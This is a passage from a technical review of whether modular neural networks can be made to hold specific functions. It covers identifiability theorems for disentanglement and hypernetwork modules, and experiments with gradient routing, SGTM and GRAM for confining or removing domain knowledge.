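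The 1999 paper also gives an exception to this result, in which the solution is unique up to rotation if there are two dimensions, the mixing functions preserve angles, and some other assumptions hold. Hyvärinen's summary of the paper in *Publications* adds the qualification that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. Recordings of drives and conversations do have temporal structure, and some later positive theorems use it.

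Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about modern networks. A disentangled representation is one in which each number tracks a single factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. Unsupervised means that the learner gets no labels for those factors. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

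$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one true factor changes every number in the alternative representation.

The proof depends on the roundness of the Gaussian distribution. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, perhaps the curve of a road and the brightness of the light, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

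$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new number has variance 1 and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. A scatter plot of the new pair looks like one of the old pair, yet each new number depends on both the curve and the light. For factors with other distributions, the proof uses each factor's cumulative distribution function to convert it to a Gaussian, applies any of infinitely many suitable rotations, and converts back.

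If a generator $m$ turns factors $z$ into images $x = m(z)$, then the generator $m \circ f^{-1}$ produces the same images from the entangled factors $\hat z = f(z)$. Here $f$ plays the role of the transformation $T$, but it must also preserve the distribution of the factors. Requiring the factors to be independent rules out some choices of $T$, but infinitely many remain.

### Twelve thousand models

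The theorem shows that bad solutions are possible, but not whether training finds them in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six regularisation strengths each on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for every combination. All the methods were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (ten here) and reconstruct the image from them. Their loss was modified to encourage disentanglement. All the models had the same architecture and optimiser. The researchers then used six measures to compare the learned numbers with the true factors, which the models had never received.

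On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Two runs with the same data, loss and settings could therefore divide the factors differently, and a run with bad settings but a good seed often scored higher than one with good settings but a bad seed.

Some runs disentangled the factors fairly well, but researchers could not reliably identify those runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The best settings from one data set, when used on another, matched or beat randomly chosen settings 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed. The researchers had fixed the range of settings in advance, so particular methods might have done better with more tuning. But tuning for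 disentanglement requires the labels that the methods were supposed to do without.

### Biases and labels

Neither theorem applies directly to staged modular training. Both concern unlabelled data and place almost no restrictions on the functions involved, whereas staged training usually uses labels and real networks learn some functions much more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that disentanglement requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions, that match the structure of the data. They say it doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice.

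Critics of a broad reading think suitable biases are common enough to change the conclusion. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that statistical independence is too weak a definition of a factor. It obtains identifiability by also requiring the Jacobian to be orthogonal, so that changes in different factors move the output in perpendicular directions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise replaces independent distributions with independent mechanisms. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) provides experimental support. Its networks were trained on tasks that combine several functions, with a penalty that encourages separate modules. The modules learned the correct functions up to scaling, which is the harmless part of the ambiguity in $y = b(ax)$.

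A bias can consistently select the wrong division. In the example with outputs $(2x, x)$, ordinary gradient descent on squared error, starting from $b = (0, 0)$, always ends at $(2.4, 1.2)$, because every step moves the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Anyone who repeated the training might conclude from the identical results that the data had determined the answer. If the intended solution was $(3, 0)$, they would be wrong, and on the new input $(4, 5)$ the system would output 15.6 instead of 12. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation statistically identifiable if separate training runs agree with one another, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they agree with the real factors behind the data. A developer who wants a particular component to hold a particular function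 needs structural identifiability, and the paper's positive theorems need an additional assumption about the data to derive it from statistical identifiability.

Labels help more than architecture in at least one comparison. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), which examines how networks trained on atomic structures separate geometry from chemical composition, found that the training objective mattered more than the network's design. But a result about two-part systems shows that labels on the final output aren't enough.

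Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied systems whose first component turns an image into concepts and whose second component turns the concepts into an answer. One task was to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended first component reads the digits, but one that reports only whether each digit is odd or even does just as well. With digits restricted to a small range, they counted 64 unintended solutions when the second component was fixed to the correct rule, and about 100,000 when both components had to learn.

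The fixed-rule case bears directly on plans to freeze a correct component and train the rest around it. With the right rule built in and all ten digits in use, a system scored 0.99 out of 1 on its answers but only 0.43 on its concepts. The learned component still gave the correct rule the wrong inputs. The systems also tended to merge different digits into one concept, which suggests that their bias towards simple solutions steered them away from the intended one.

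In another experiment, similar to the two-number example, the training pairs were odd–odd, even–even and odd–even, and the test pairs were even–odd. A system can fit the training pairs by coding odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second from the first, but on the new pairs that gives $-1$, which is not a valid answer. Without extra labels, the trained system scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on new ones. With labels for the digits, it scored 0.97 on familiar pairs but only 0.40 on new ones, because the second component can still learn the wrong rule when the first reads digits correctly. Training the second component directly on true digits and answers made no difference by itself. Combining this training with the digit labels raised the score on new pairs to 0.97, but the second component still scored only 0.69 when tested separately on those pairs.

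Changing the task had a larger effect than most of the remedies the researchers tried. When the system had to give the sum of the digits instead of the sum's parity, no unintended solutions existed, as one can prove by counting. The same type of model that scored 0.09 on concepts in the parity task scored 0.99 in the sum task, without any labels for individual digits, and its second component scored 1.00.

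## The view that the division can be recovered under stated conditions

In the digit experiments, asking for the sum of the digits instead of its parity removed every unintended solution. Supporters of the third view generalise from cases like this. They look for conditions on the data and the network under which only one division of the work fits, apart from supposedly harmless differences such as the order of the modules. Such a division is called identifiable. The theorems are correct, and some are surprisingly strong. Whether they help a developer depends on how closely real training meets their conditions and how harmless the remaining differences are.

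### Recovering a teacher's modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, use two networks, a teacher that produces the data and a student that learns to imitate it. The teacher contains $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$, and each task mixes a few of them:

$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}, \qquad f(x; z) = a^{\top}\psi\big(W(z)\,x\big).$$

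The vector $z$ specifies how much of each module the task uses, $\psi$ is the neurons' nonlinear function, and all tasks share the output weights $a$. A network that generates another network's weights in this way is called a hypernetwork. The student has the same form, with its own modules $\hat\Theta$. It receives inputs and the teacher's outputs but never $z$, so it must fit its own mixture $\hat z$ for each task.

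The theorem has three main conditions:

1. Every module appears in at least one training task.
2. Shared modules link the tasks. Call all the tasks that use the same set of modules a family. It must be possible to get from any family to any other by steps between families that have a module in common.
3. The student has exactly as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

There are technical conditions too. For example, the inputs must cover the whole input space, and the tasks within a family must vary enough. If a student then reaches zero loss on the training tasks, it can also fit every other mixture of the modules perfectly. Schug and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to recovering the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation:

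$$a_{\sigma(i)}\,\Theta_{\sigma(i)} = \epsilon_i\,\hat a_i\,\hat\Theta_i F \quad \text{for every hidden neuron } i.$$

Here $\Theta_i$ collects neuron $i$'s weights from all $M$ modules, $\sigma$ reorders the neurons, each $\epsilon_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, and $F$ is an invertible matrix. The same $F$ and $\sigma$ apply to all modules.

The student needs only $K+1$ randomly drawn tasks for each family that uses $K$ modules. For 20 modules linked in a chain of 19 pairs, 57 tasks are enough (three per pair), although the modules can form more than a million combinations.

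### Six modules and a missing link

Schug and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a teacher that has six modules. The training tasks come from four families, which use modules {1,2}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {5,6}. The student will probably fail on a new task that uses modules 1 and 6, even though it has encountered every module, because no training task links the first three modules to the last three. Adding a fifth family that uses {3,4} provides this link, and the student can then solve any combination.

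The problem is the order of the neurons, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a teacher has two neurons and two modules, and each neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For some input, each module sends 2 to the first neuron and $-2$ to the second, so either module alone produces an output of 2. A student could learn module 2 with the neurons swapped, sending $-2$ to the first and 2 to the second, and it would still output 2 for either module alone. But when both modules are active, the teacher's neurons receive 4 and $-4$ and it outputs 4, while the student's neurons both receive 0 and it outputs 0. A training task that used both modules would have exposed the mismatch.

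This is a problem for the first view, because training each module alone on its own task is the most disconnected training possible, and it can produce modules that are individually perfect but don't work together. When Schug and colleagues used exactly one module per training task, their hypernetworks did poorly on new combinations. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for hypernetworks that solve one-dimensional grid puzzles. These hypernetworks had been trained on each transformation, but their rate of exact solutions on ten new compositions was near zero. Composing transformations is different from adding weights, so the theorem doesn't directly predict this result. Adapters trained on the same frozen model are probably less prone to the problem, since the frozen weights largely fix the order of the neurons.

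### Students that are too large

The third condition excludes students with enough capacity to memorise the training tasks. A student with one module per training task could fit every task separately and learn nothing about what the tasks share. Another of the paper's counterexamples shows that spare neurons can also prevent recovery of the division.

Let the teacher have one neuron and three modules, which send it signals $A$, $B$ and $C$. The training families use {1,2} and {2,3}, so they cover every module and are linked. Give the student three neurons. The first receives $A$ and $B$, the second receives $B$ and $C$, and the third receives only $B$ and has its output subtracted. On tasks with modules 1 and 2, the student computes

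$$\psi(A+B) + \psi(B) - \psi(B) = \psi(A+B),$$

which is correct, and the same cancellation works for modules 2 and 3. With all three modules active, it computes $\psi(A+B) + \psi(B+C) - \psi(B)$ instead of $\psi(A+B+C)$. If $A = 2$, $B = -1$ and $C = 2$, the student outputs 2 and the teacher outputs 3.

In practice, extra size did less harm than this example might suggest. Schug and colleagues measured how well trained students' modules aligned with the teacher's after the best linear transformation. Alignment was high when the tasks were linked and noticeably lower when they weren't. Making the student slightly larger than the teacher helped, because it made the loss easier to minimise. When tasks simply switched modules on or off, alignment fell noticeably once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons and twice its modules, and adjusting weight decay didn't fix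 this. When tasks mixed the modules in continuously varying amounts, extra size seemed to do no harm. The theorem doesn't explain this, so training probably favoured the right solution.

One experiment comes close to the question of objectives. An agent collected coloured objects in a grid world, and each task's reward combined up to three of eight hidden preferences. The hypernetworks had to infer each task's preferences from examples of optimal behaviour, then predict the value of each action in a new layout. On unseen combinations of preferences, they outperformed two standard methods without such modules. Their error rose when training combined preferences only within separate clusters, even though it included a comparable number of combinations. Preferences can therefore serve as modules in this kind of learning problem. But the test measured how well the whole network predicted values,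 and didn't locate any preference in a particular component.

### What "up to a linear transformation" permits

Suppose the teacher has two modules and a student learns their sum and difference, $\hat\Theta^{(1)} = \Theta^{(1)} + \Theta^{(2)}$ and $\hat\Theta^{(2)} = \Theta^{(1)} - \Theta^{(2)}$. It can reproduce any task, because

$$z^{(1)}\Theta^{(1)} + z^{(2)}\Theta^{(2)} = \frac{z^{(1)}+z^{(2)}}{2}\,\hat\Theta^{(1)} + \frac{z^{(1)}-z^{(2)}}{2}\,\hat\Theta^{(2)}.$$

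This student fully satisfies the theorem, yet both of its modules mix the teacher's two functions. If $\Theta^{(1)}$ were a driving skill and $\Theta^{(2)}$ a preference for some destination, deleting the first student module on a task that needs only the skill would leave $\tfrac12\Theta^{(1)} - \tfrac12\Theta^{(2)}$, which is half the skill plus an aversion to the destination. This ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only good performance on new tasks, but it can defeat an attempt to freeze or remove one function.

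Labels can remove this ambiguity. The two mixtures are related by $\hat z = Fz$, so a developer who knows the true $z$ for $M$ suitably different tasks can solve for $F$ and separate the modules. Schug and colleagues estimate $F$ in much this way to measure alignment, which they can do because they built the teacher and therefore know $z$. A developer working with real data would first need to know which functions each task uses, and in what amounts.

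Even when a theorem leaves only the order of the modules undetermined, it doesn't guarantee which component holds which module. The developer has to find that out after training or assign the roles by some other means, such as a label for one stage.

### Extra information about the data

Other theorems leave less ambiguity by assuming that the learner receives more information. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds an observed variable $u$, such as a class label, the time or the previous observation. It assumes that the hidden factors are independent once $u$ is known and that their distributions change with $u$.

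This defeats the rotation that undermined independence as a criterion. Rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees gives new factors with covariance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_1) - \operatorname{Var}(z_2)}{2}.$$

If both variances are always 1, the rotated factors have zero covariance and the rotation can't be detected. If $u$ records whether a car is in the mountains, the road's curve might have variance 4 there while the brightness still has variance 1. The rotated factors then have covariance 1.5, so they aren't independent and no longer fit the assumptions.

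In the simplest case, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the true factors $z^*$ and the learned factors $z$ satisfy

$$\big(T_1^*(z_1^*), \dots, T_n^*(z_n^*)\big) = A\,\big(T_1(z_1), \dots, T_n(z_n)\big),$$

where each $T$ is a function of a single factor and $A$ is an invertible matrix. In general $A$ can still mix the factors. Often it only reorders them, roughly when $u$ changes more than their averages. In the driving example, a $u$ that shifted the averages and left both variances at 1 would leave the covariance at zero and the rotation undetected.

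The conditions on training are demanding. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the theory requires Khemakhem and colleagues' method to have an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an approximation to the factors' distribution that can be exact, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum.

Weak supervision supplies partial information, such as labels for some factors, pairs of examples that share a factor, or a judgement about which of two objects is larger. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties and explains them with a generator that draws shapes from a list of numbers. The first number is consistent with size if no other number affects size, and restricted to size if changing it affects nothing but size. It can be consistent without being restricted if it also changes the colour, or restricted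 without being consistent if the second number also affects size.

The distinction is also useful for modules. Consistency resembles the requirement in function confinement that no other component can do the job. Restrictiveness excludes one form of leakage, in which a component does some of another's work. Shu and colleagues show that some common kinds of supervision don't guarantee disentanglement, such as labelling only style when the aim is to separate style from content. They also give rules for combining guarantees. For example, if the first two numbers together are consistent with size and shape, and the last two with shape and colour, then the second number is consistent with shape. If every number is consistent with its own factor, full disentanglement follows.

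The learner may not need to be told which factors a pair shares. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), also led by Locatello, uses pairs of images in which some unknown factors stay the same. Images of a scene before and after a robot moves something could form such a pair. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the factors become identifiable if the learner knows how many of them changed in each pair. This requires much less information than full labels, but someone still has to decide what counts as one factor.

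### Restricting the architecture

A theorem can instead restrict how the hidden factors combine. *MOSAIC* (2026), which looks for modules in scientific time series, uses an additive decoder, in which each factor makes a separate contribution to the observations:

$$g(z) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(z_j).$$

If the true process and the model are both exactly additive, the module structure is identifiable. The factors are also identifiable, up to their order and a smooth, invertible change to each one, but this second result relies on an earlier theorem and a further assumption. Additivity excludes interactions, so it fails for images in which one object hides another. It would also fail if a preference mattered only when the agent held a certain belief.

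Other positive results concern recovering the weights of ordinary networks from complete knowledge of the function they compute. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) describes conditions under which the function determines all the layers before the last hidden one, up to reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive amounts. The last hidden layer need not be identifiable. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for identifiability that can be checked on two-layer pieces of a deep network. These theorems take the function and the architecture as given, so a developer can't use them to predict which function training will produce. Networks that agree on the training data can still compute different functions.

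### Modules learned in stages

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine identifiability with staged training in *MoRe*. They assume that sequential data come from a hierarchy in which fundamental factors influence more specific ones after a delay, but never the reverse. In their example, solving an integral may first require some algebra, so algebra influences integration a step later.

The layers can be separated because their present states are independent given the past. By the first theorem, any model that reproduces the data distribution keeps the layers separate, provided that different pasts change the present in sufficiently varied ways and that the learner is given the number of layers and the number of factors in each. Factors within a layer can still mix unless a further assumption about sparse connections holds. The second theorem shows that an order for the layers compatible with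 the true influences can be recovered. That order is certain to be unique only if every factor in an earlier layer affects every factor in each later one.

In the staged procedure, the system keeps a library of learned modules. At each stage it checks which modules the new data use, holds those fixed, and trains new ones only for what those modules don't capture. Sun and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four task families built from eight underlying factors. Every run ended with exactly eight modules, and the final representation almost perfectly matched one trained on all the data at once. This is some of the best evidence that staged training can recover an intended division, though the data were synthetic and satisfied the assumptions.

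The procedure also needs the factors to produce observations in the same way at every stage. When the experimenters rotated the later observations, the system still recovered the factors well, with a correlation of about 0.97, but only half of its decisions about which old modules to reuse were right. A system can therefore recover a function without recognising that a frozen module already performs it.

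The theorems apply to any model that reproduces the data distribution, however it was trained, so they don't prove that staging leads to such a model. Recovery also weakened as the number of factors grew. In the simpler, linear experiments, the correlation with the true factors was 0.99 for up to 24 factors, but 0.85 for 128. When Sun and colleagues used the internal activity of a real language model, they showed that modules were selective for certain topics, but they had no known true division to compare the modules with.

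### How closely practice fits

Schug and colleagues' size condition is hard even to state for a real system. The teacher in their theorem is a network of known size, but recordings of drives come from the world, and nobody knows how many modules the world has. A large model would presumably violate any reasonable version of the condition. Modules can also be too small. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, the ordinary layers around the modules took over part of the intended functions when the modules had too few layers.

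Whether the theorem applies also depends on the kind of module. Schug and colleagues' modules are matrices that the network adds together before it processes an input. In their survey, Pfeiffer and colleagues call hypernetwork-generated modules "entangled" because they share parameters and so aren't strictly autonomous. A weighted sum of LoRA adapters looks fairly similar to the theorem's setting, but the theorem doesn't cover a world model that passes predictions to a policy.

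Large ordinary networks with no built-in modules can also generalise to new combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks on data from the same kind of teacher, with a description of each task as an extra input. Performance on unseen combinations improved with more training tasks and larger networks. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks explained at least 95% of the variance on unseen tasks for all six ways of describing the task that they tried. They also prove that the number of neurons needed for a general solution grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorising every combination takes exponentially more capacity, which may be why training tends to find the general solution.

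Breaking the size condition therefore needn't ruin generalisation, but it does break the link between generalisation and modules. In the original theorem, a student that handles every combination must have recovered the teacher's modules. An ordinary network can handle the combinations without any named component that corresponds to a module. Redhardt and colleagues could identify which modules a task used by applying a linear decoder to the network's internal activity, but this locates information about the task, not the part of the network that performs the computation. Success on new combinations is therefore weak evidence of function confinement.

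Scale doesn't remove the conditions on the data. Redhardt and colleagues prove that linked tasks remain necessary for any kind of student, because without them different teachers can produce identical training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that the diversity of the training data mattered for vision models, not just its quantity. With limited diversity, accuracy was 27–95% lower on unseen combinations, and adding more data of the same kind wasn't enough to fix it.

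Zero loss may be the most misleading idealisation. The theorem allows a linking family to be arbitrarily rare, because an average loss of exactly zero rules out any error on it. Real training stops before the loss reaches zero. If the family that links {1,2,3} to {4,5,6} makes up 1% of the training tasks, a student that gets it badly wrong adds only a hundredth of that error to its average loss, and could look almost perfect. Redhardt and colleagues found a related effect in their experiments, where generalisation dropped noticeably if a few modules were rare.

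In their theorems about teachers and students, Schug and colleagues prove what follows if a student reaches zero loss, and Redhardt and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small general solution exists. Neither theorem establishes when gradient descent is guaranteed to find the right solution.

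## The view that training signals can be steered to a chosen component

The theorems on identifiability describe solutions that gradient descent may never reach. On the fourth view, developers should intervene in gradient descent itself by choosing which weights each training example may update, so that a function develops in the component meant for it. Cloud and colleagues introduced this method, gradient routing, in 2024, and researchers have since tested versions of it on larger models and messier data. No theorem guarantees that it works, but the experimental evidence is fairly strong, and one set of experiments compares it directly with staged training.

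### Labels, masks and deletion

Suppose developers want a language model to keep its knowledge of virology in one block of neurons. They first label the virology texts in the training data. The whole network predicts each labelled text as usual, but a mask then stops the gradient from reaching anything except the chosen block, so only that block learns from the text. Unlabelled texts train the whole network. After training, the developers can delete the block, which should remove the model's knowledge of virology.

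The mask takes one line of code. If a layer outputs $h$, the next layer receives

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(h),$$

where sg is a stop-gradient and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The value of $h'$ is always $h$, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. The gradient passes back in full where $m$ is 1 and not at all where $m$ is 0.

Freezing is the special case in which the mask depends on the stage of training rather than on the example. Freezing and per-example masking give the same kind of guarantee. A labelled example can't change the weights its mask protects, but those weights may still learn the same thing from unlabelled text.

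Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder to compress each picture into 32 numbers and reconstruct it. Digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder on each half without changing the encoder. The decoder for the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image whatever the digit was. This is a strict test of function confinement, because the decoder's training should have found any usable information about digits 0 to 4 in those numbers.

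The same work has evidence against the view that separating and freezing is enough. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 learns a code that also lets a decoder reconstruct 5 to 9 quite accurately. Keeping data away from a component doesn't stop it from representing that data, since digits such as 3 and 8 share strokes. Gradient routing overcame this with help from a penalty on the size of the code's 32 numbers, which discourages the network from using more of them than it needs.

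### Absorption

If developers could find every virology text, they could leave them all out of training. Gradient routing is most useful when they can find only some of the texts, and it then depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In an experiment on a language model with 303 million weights, researchers let the gradient through only one entry of the residual stream, the vector that the model's layers share, whenever the next word was "California". After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry were forms of "California", followed by others such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there.

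The proposed explanation has three steps. Labelled examples create features in the chosen component that are useful beyond those examples. These features are then active when the network predicts related unlabelled text, so the prediction is already fairly good. That leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Let the network's output on virology text be $c + m$, where $c$ comes from the general weights and $m$ from the virology module. Both start at 0 and the right answer is 1. Each example moves the weights it may update by an amount proportional to the remaining error, $1 - c - m$. If a fraction $p$ of the examples have labels and the two kinds arrive evenly mixed, $m$ learns from all of them and $c$ only from the unlabelled ones, so training ends at

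$$m = \frac{1}{2-p}, \qquad c = \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

With half the labels missing, $m$ is 2/3 and $c$ is 1/3. Deleting the module removes two-thirds of the function, even though half of the examples trained every component. Real networks may do better, because absorption can reinforce itself. For example, if a module's output is a product of two weights, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a module that already contributes a lot also learns faster.

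Absorption requires the module to take part in the prediction. DEMix layers, an earlier design, give each domain its own expert (a separate block of neurons) in every layer and run only the expert for the current text's domain. An unlabelled virology text goes to the general expert while the virology expert is switched off. Of the two, only the general expert is then updated to reduce the error, so $c$ rises to 1.

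Cloud and colleagues saw this difference in a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. For gradient routing, they added neurons to some layers, routed the labelled stories there, deleted the neurons after training and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When the labels were complete, filtering (leaving the stories out and training from scratch) was the hardest to undo. When labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. DEMix failed unless the labels were complete. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

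The largest experiment in the 2024 work was less convincing. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged general text even more than virology text. After they partly repaired the model on general text and briefly retrained it on virology, its loss was still 0.182 above the original level on virology but only 0.032 above on general text. The gap remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, which is good evidence of absorption. But a reader pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because the repair used many different general texts while the retraining reused two virology texts. The researchers repeated the test with retraining on ordinary training data and found a smaller gap of about 0.1.

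### Masks on weights

These early masks acted on activations, the values that pass between layers, which had two drawbacks. Suppose again that $h = f_\theta(x)$ and $y = g_\phi(h)$. Blocking the gradient at $h$ protects $\theta$, but the weights $\phi$, which take $h$ as input, still learn from the labelled text. The block also distorts the training of earlier layers, which no longer receive the part of the signal that should have come back through $h$.

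*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) moves the masks to the weights. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes every gradient normally, then zeroes those of all weights outside the chosen component. It also switches the component off for some text that is clearly unrelated to the target domain, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with no confident label updates all the weights.

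SGTM was tested on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was assigned one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. Leakage into the general weights was measured by deleting the Spanish component and estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict the language equally well. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. This is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100% for filtering, which lets unlabelled text train the model as usual. Leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

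Shilov and colleagues then turned off the masks and measured which weights each language would update. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the Spanish component than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage unless the direction of the gradients matters a lot. Later toy experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) didn't show a strong separation between components, and the paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak. The reduced leakage when labels are missing is therefore better established than absorption as its explanation.

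A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target and a model of 254 million weights. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so articles labelled as something else could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured each loss of performance as the percentage of training that would have to be cut from an ordinary model to make it perform as badly. On biology, SGTM lost 99%, the weak filter 95% and the strict filter 96%. On the neighbouring subjects, SGTM lost 38%, the weak filter 7% and the strict filter 67%. SGTM also lost 5% on general knowledge, while both filters led to gains because the computation they saved was used to train on more general text.

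The removal was hard to reverse. Retraining the SGTM model on data that included biology took 350 steps to restore the original performance, the same as for the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a topic, needed only 50. SGTM was resilient partly because it produced a slightly worse model overall. When compared with filtered models of equal general performance, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one.

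The most important result for anyone who wants a component to hold a function is in an appendix. The model had already lost 85% on biology before the biology component was deleted. The strict masks had mostly prevented the model from learning biology, so the component contained little to remove. A version with looser masks and a larger component lost 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, which is much closer to real confinement. Measuring the damage only after deletion wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

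### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, needed components that worked when switched on, because they wanted one model to serve users with different permissions. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might get advanced virology, for instance, and everyone else the same model without it. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds one small module per specialist domain to the feedforward block of every layer:

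$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the general block and is always on. The other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0.

On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only with a fixed probability and otherwise freezes them for that batch. On general text, training always updates the general weights. It sometimes also activates and updates a randomly chosen module, so that general performance doesn't come to depend on which modules are present. Each set of weights has its own optimiser, which takes no step while that set is frozen.

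Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training the baseline needs to reach the model's loss}}{\text{training the baseline needs to reach its own final loss}}.$$

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through its training.

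The smallest experiment used a model with 26 million weights and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got modules, and the other 44 served as general data. Producing the five configurations compared here (one with no special topic and four with one each) took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM.

| Method | General topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
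|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The model scored a ratio of 0.77 on a topic it is supposed to lack, about the same as models that had never read those stories. The ratio is this high because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to guess at random on the unwanted topics, mostly hid the model's ability to predict them, since brief retraining restored it almost completely. DEMix had no general block that was always on, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the data.

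GRAM's most revealing setting is how often the general weights learn from specialist text. When they never did, the ratios were 0.90 on general topics, 0.88 on topics with their module on and 0.69 on topics with it off. When they always did, all three rose, to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Strict weight confinement therefore made the modules worse at their own jobs. In the main story experiment the general weights learned from 30% of specialist batches, and in the next experiment from half. GRAM thus gives up weight confinement on purpose and still achieves a good approximation of function confinement. (In the extreme case where the general weights always learned, the modules still mattered, presumably because they had shared the work of prediction throughout.)

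For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, papers and code. They added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25%, for each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text and on the specialist domains, both with a domain's module on and with it off, using a fifth of the total training compute. Retraining on about half a million tokens from a removed domain restored little of the model's performance on it. As the researchers gradually raised a module's output from zero to full strength, performance on its domain rose smoothly to about the baseline's level while general performance stayed flat, as one would expect if the module carried the knowledge.

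The result held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between retained and removed domains widened as models grew, for both filtering and GRAM. However, the ratios are relative to a baseline of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed domains. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

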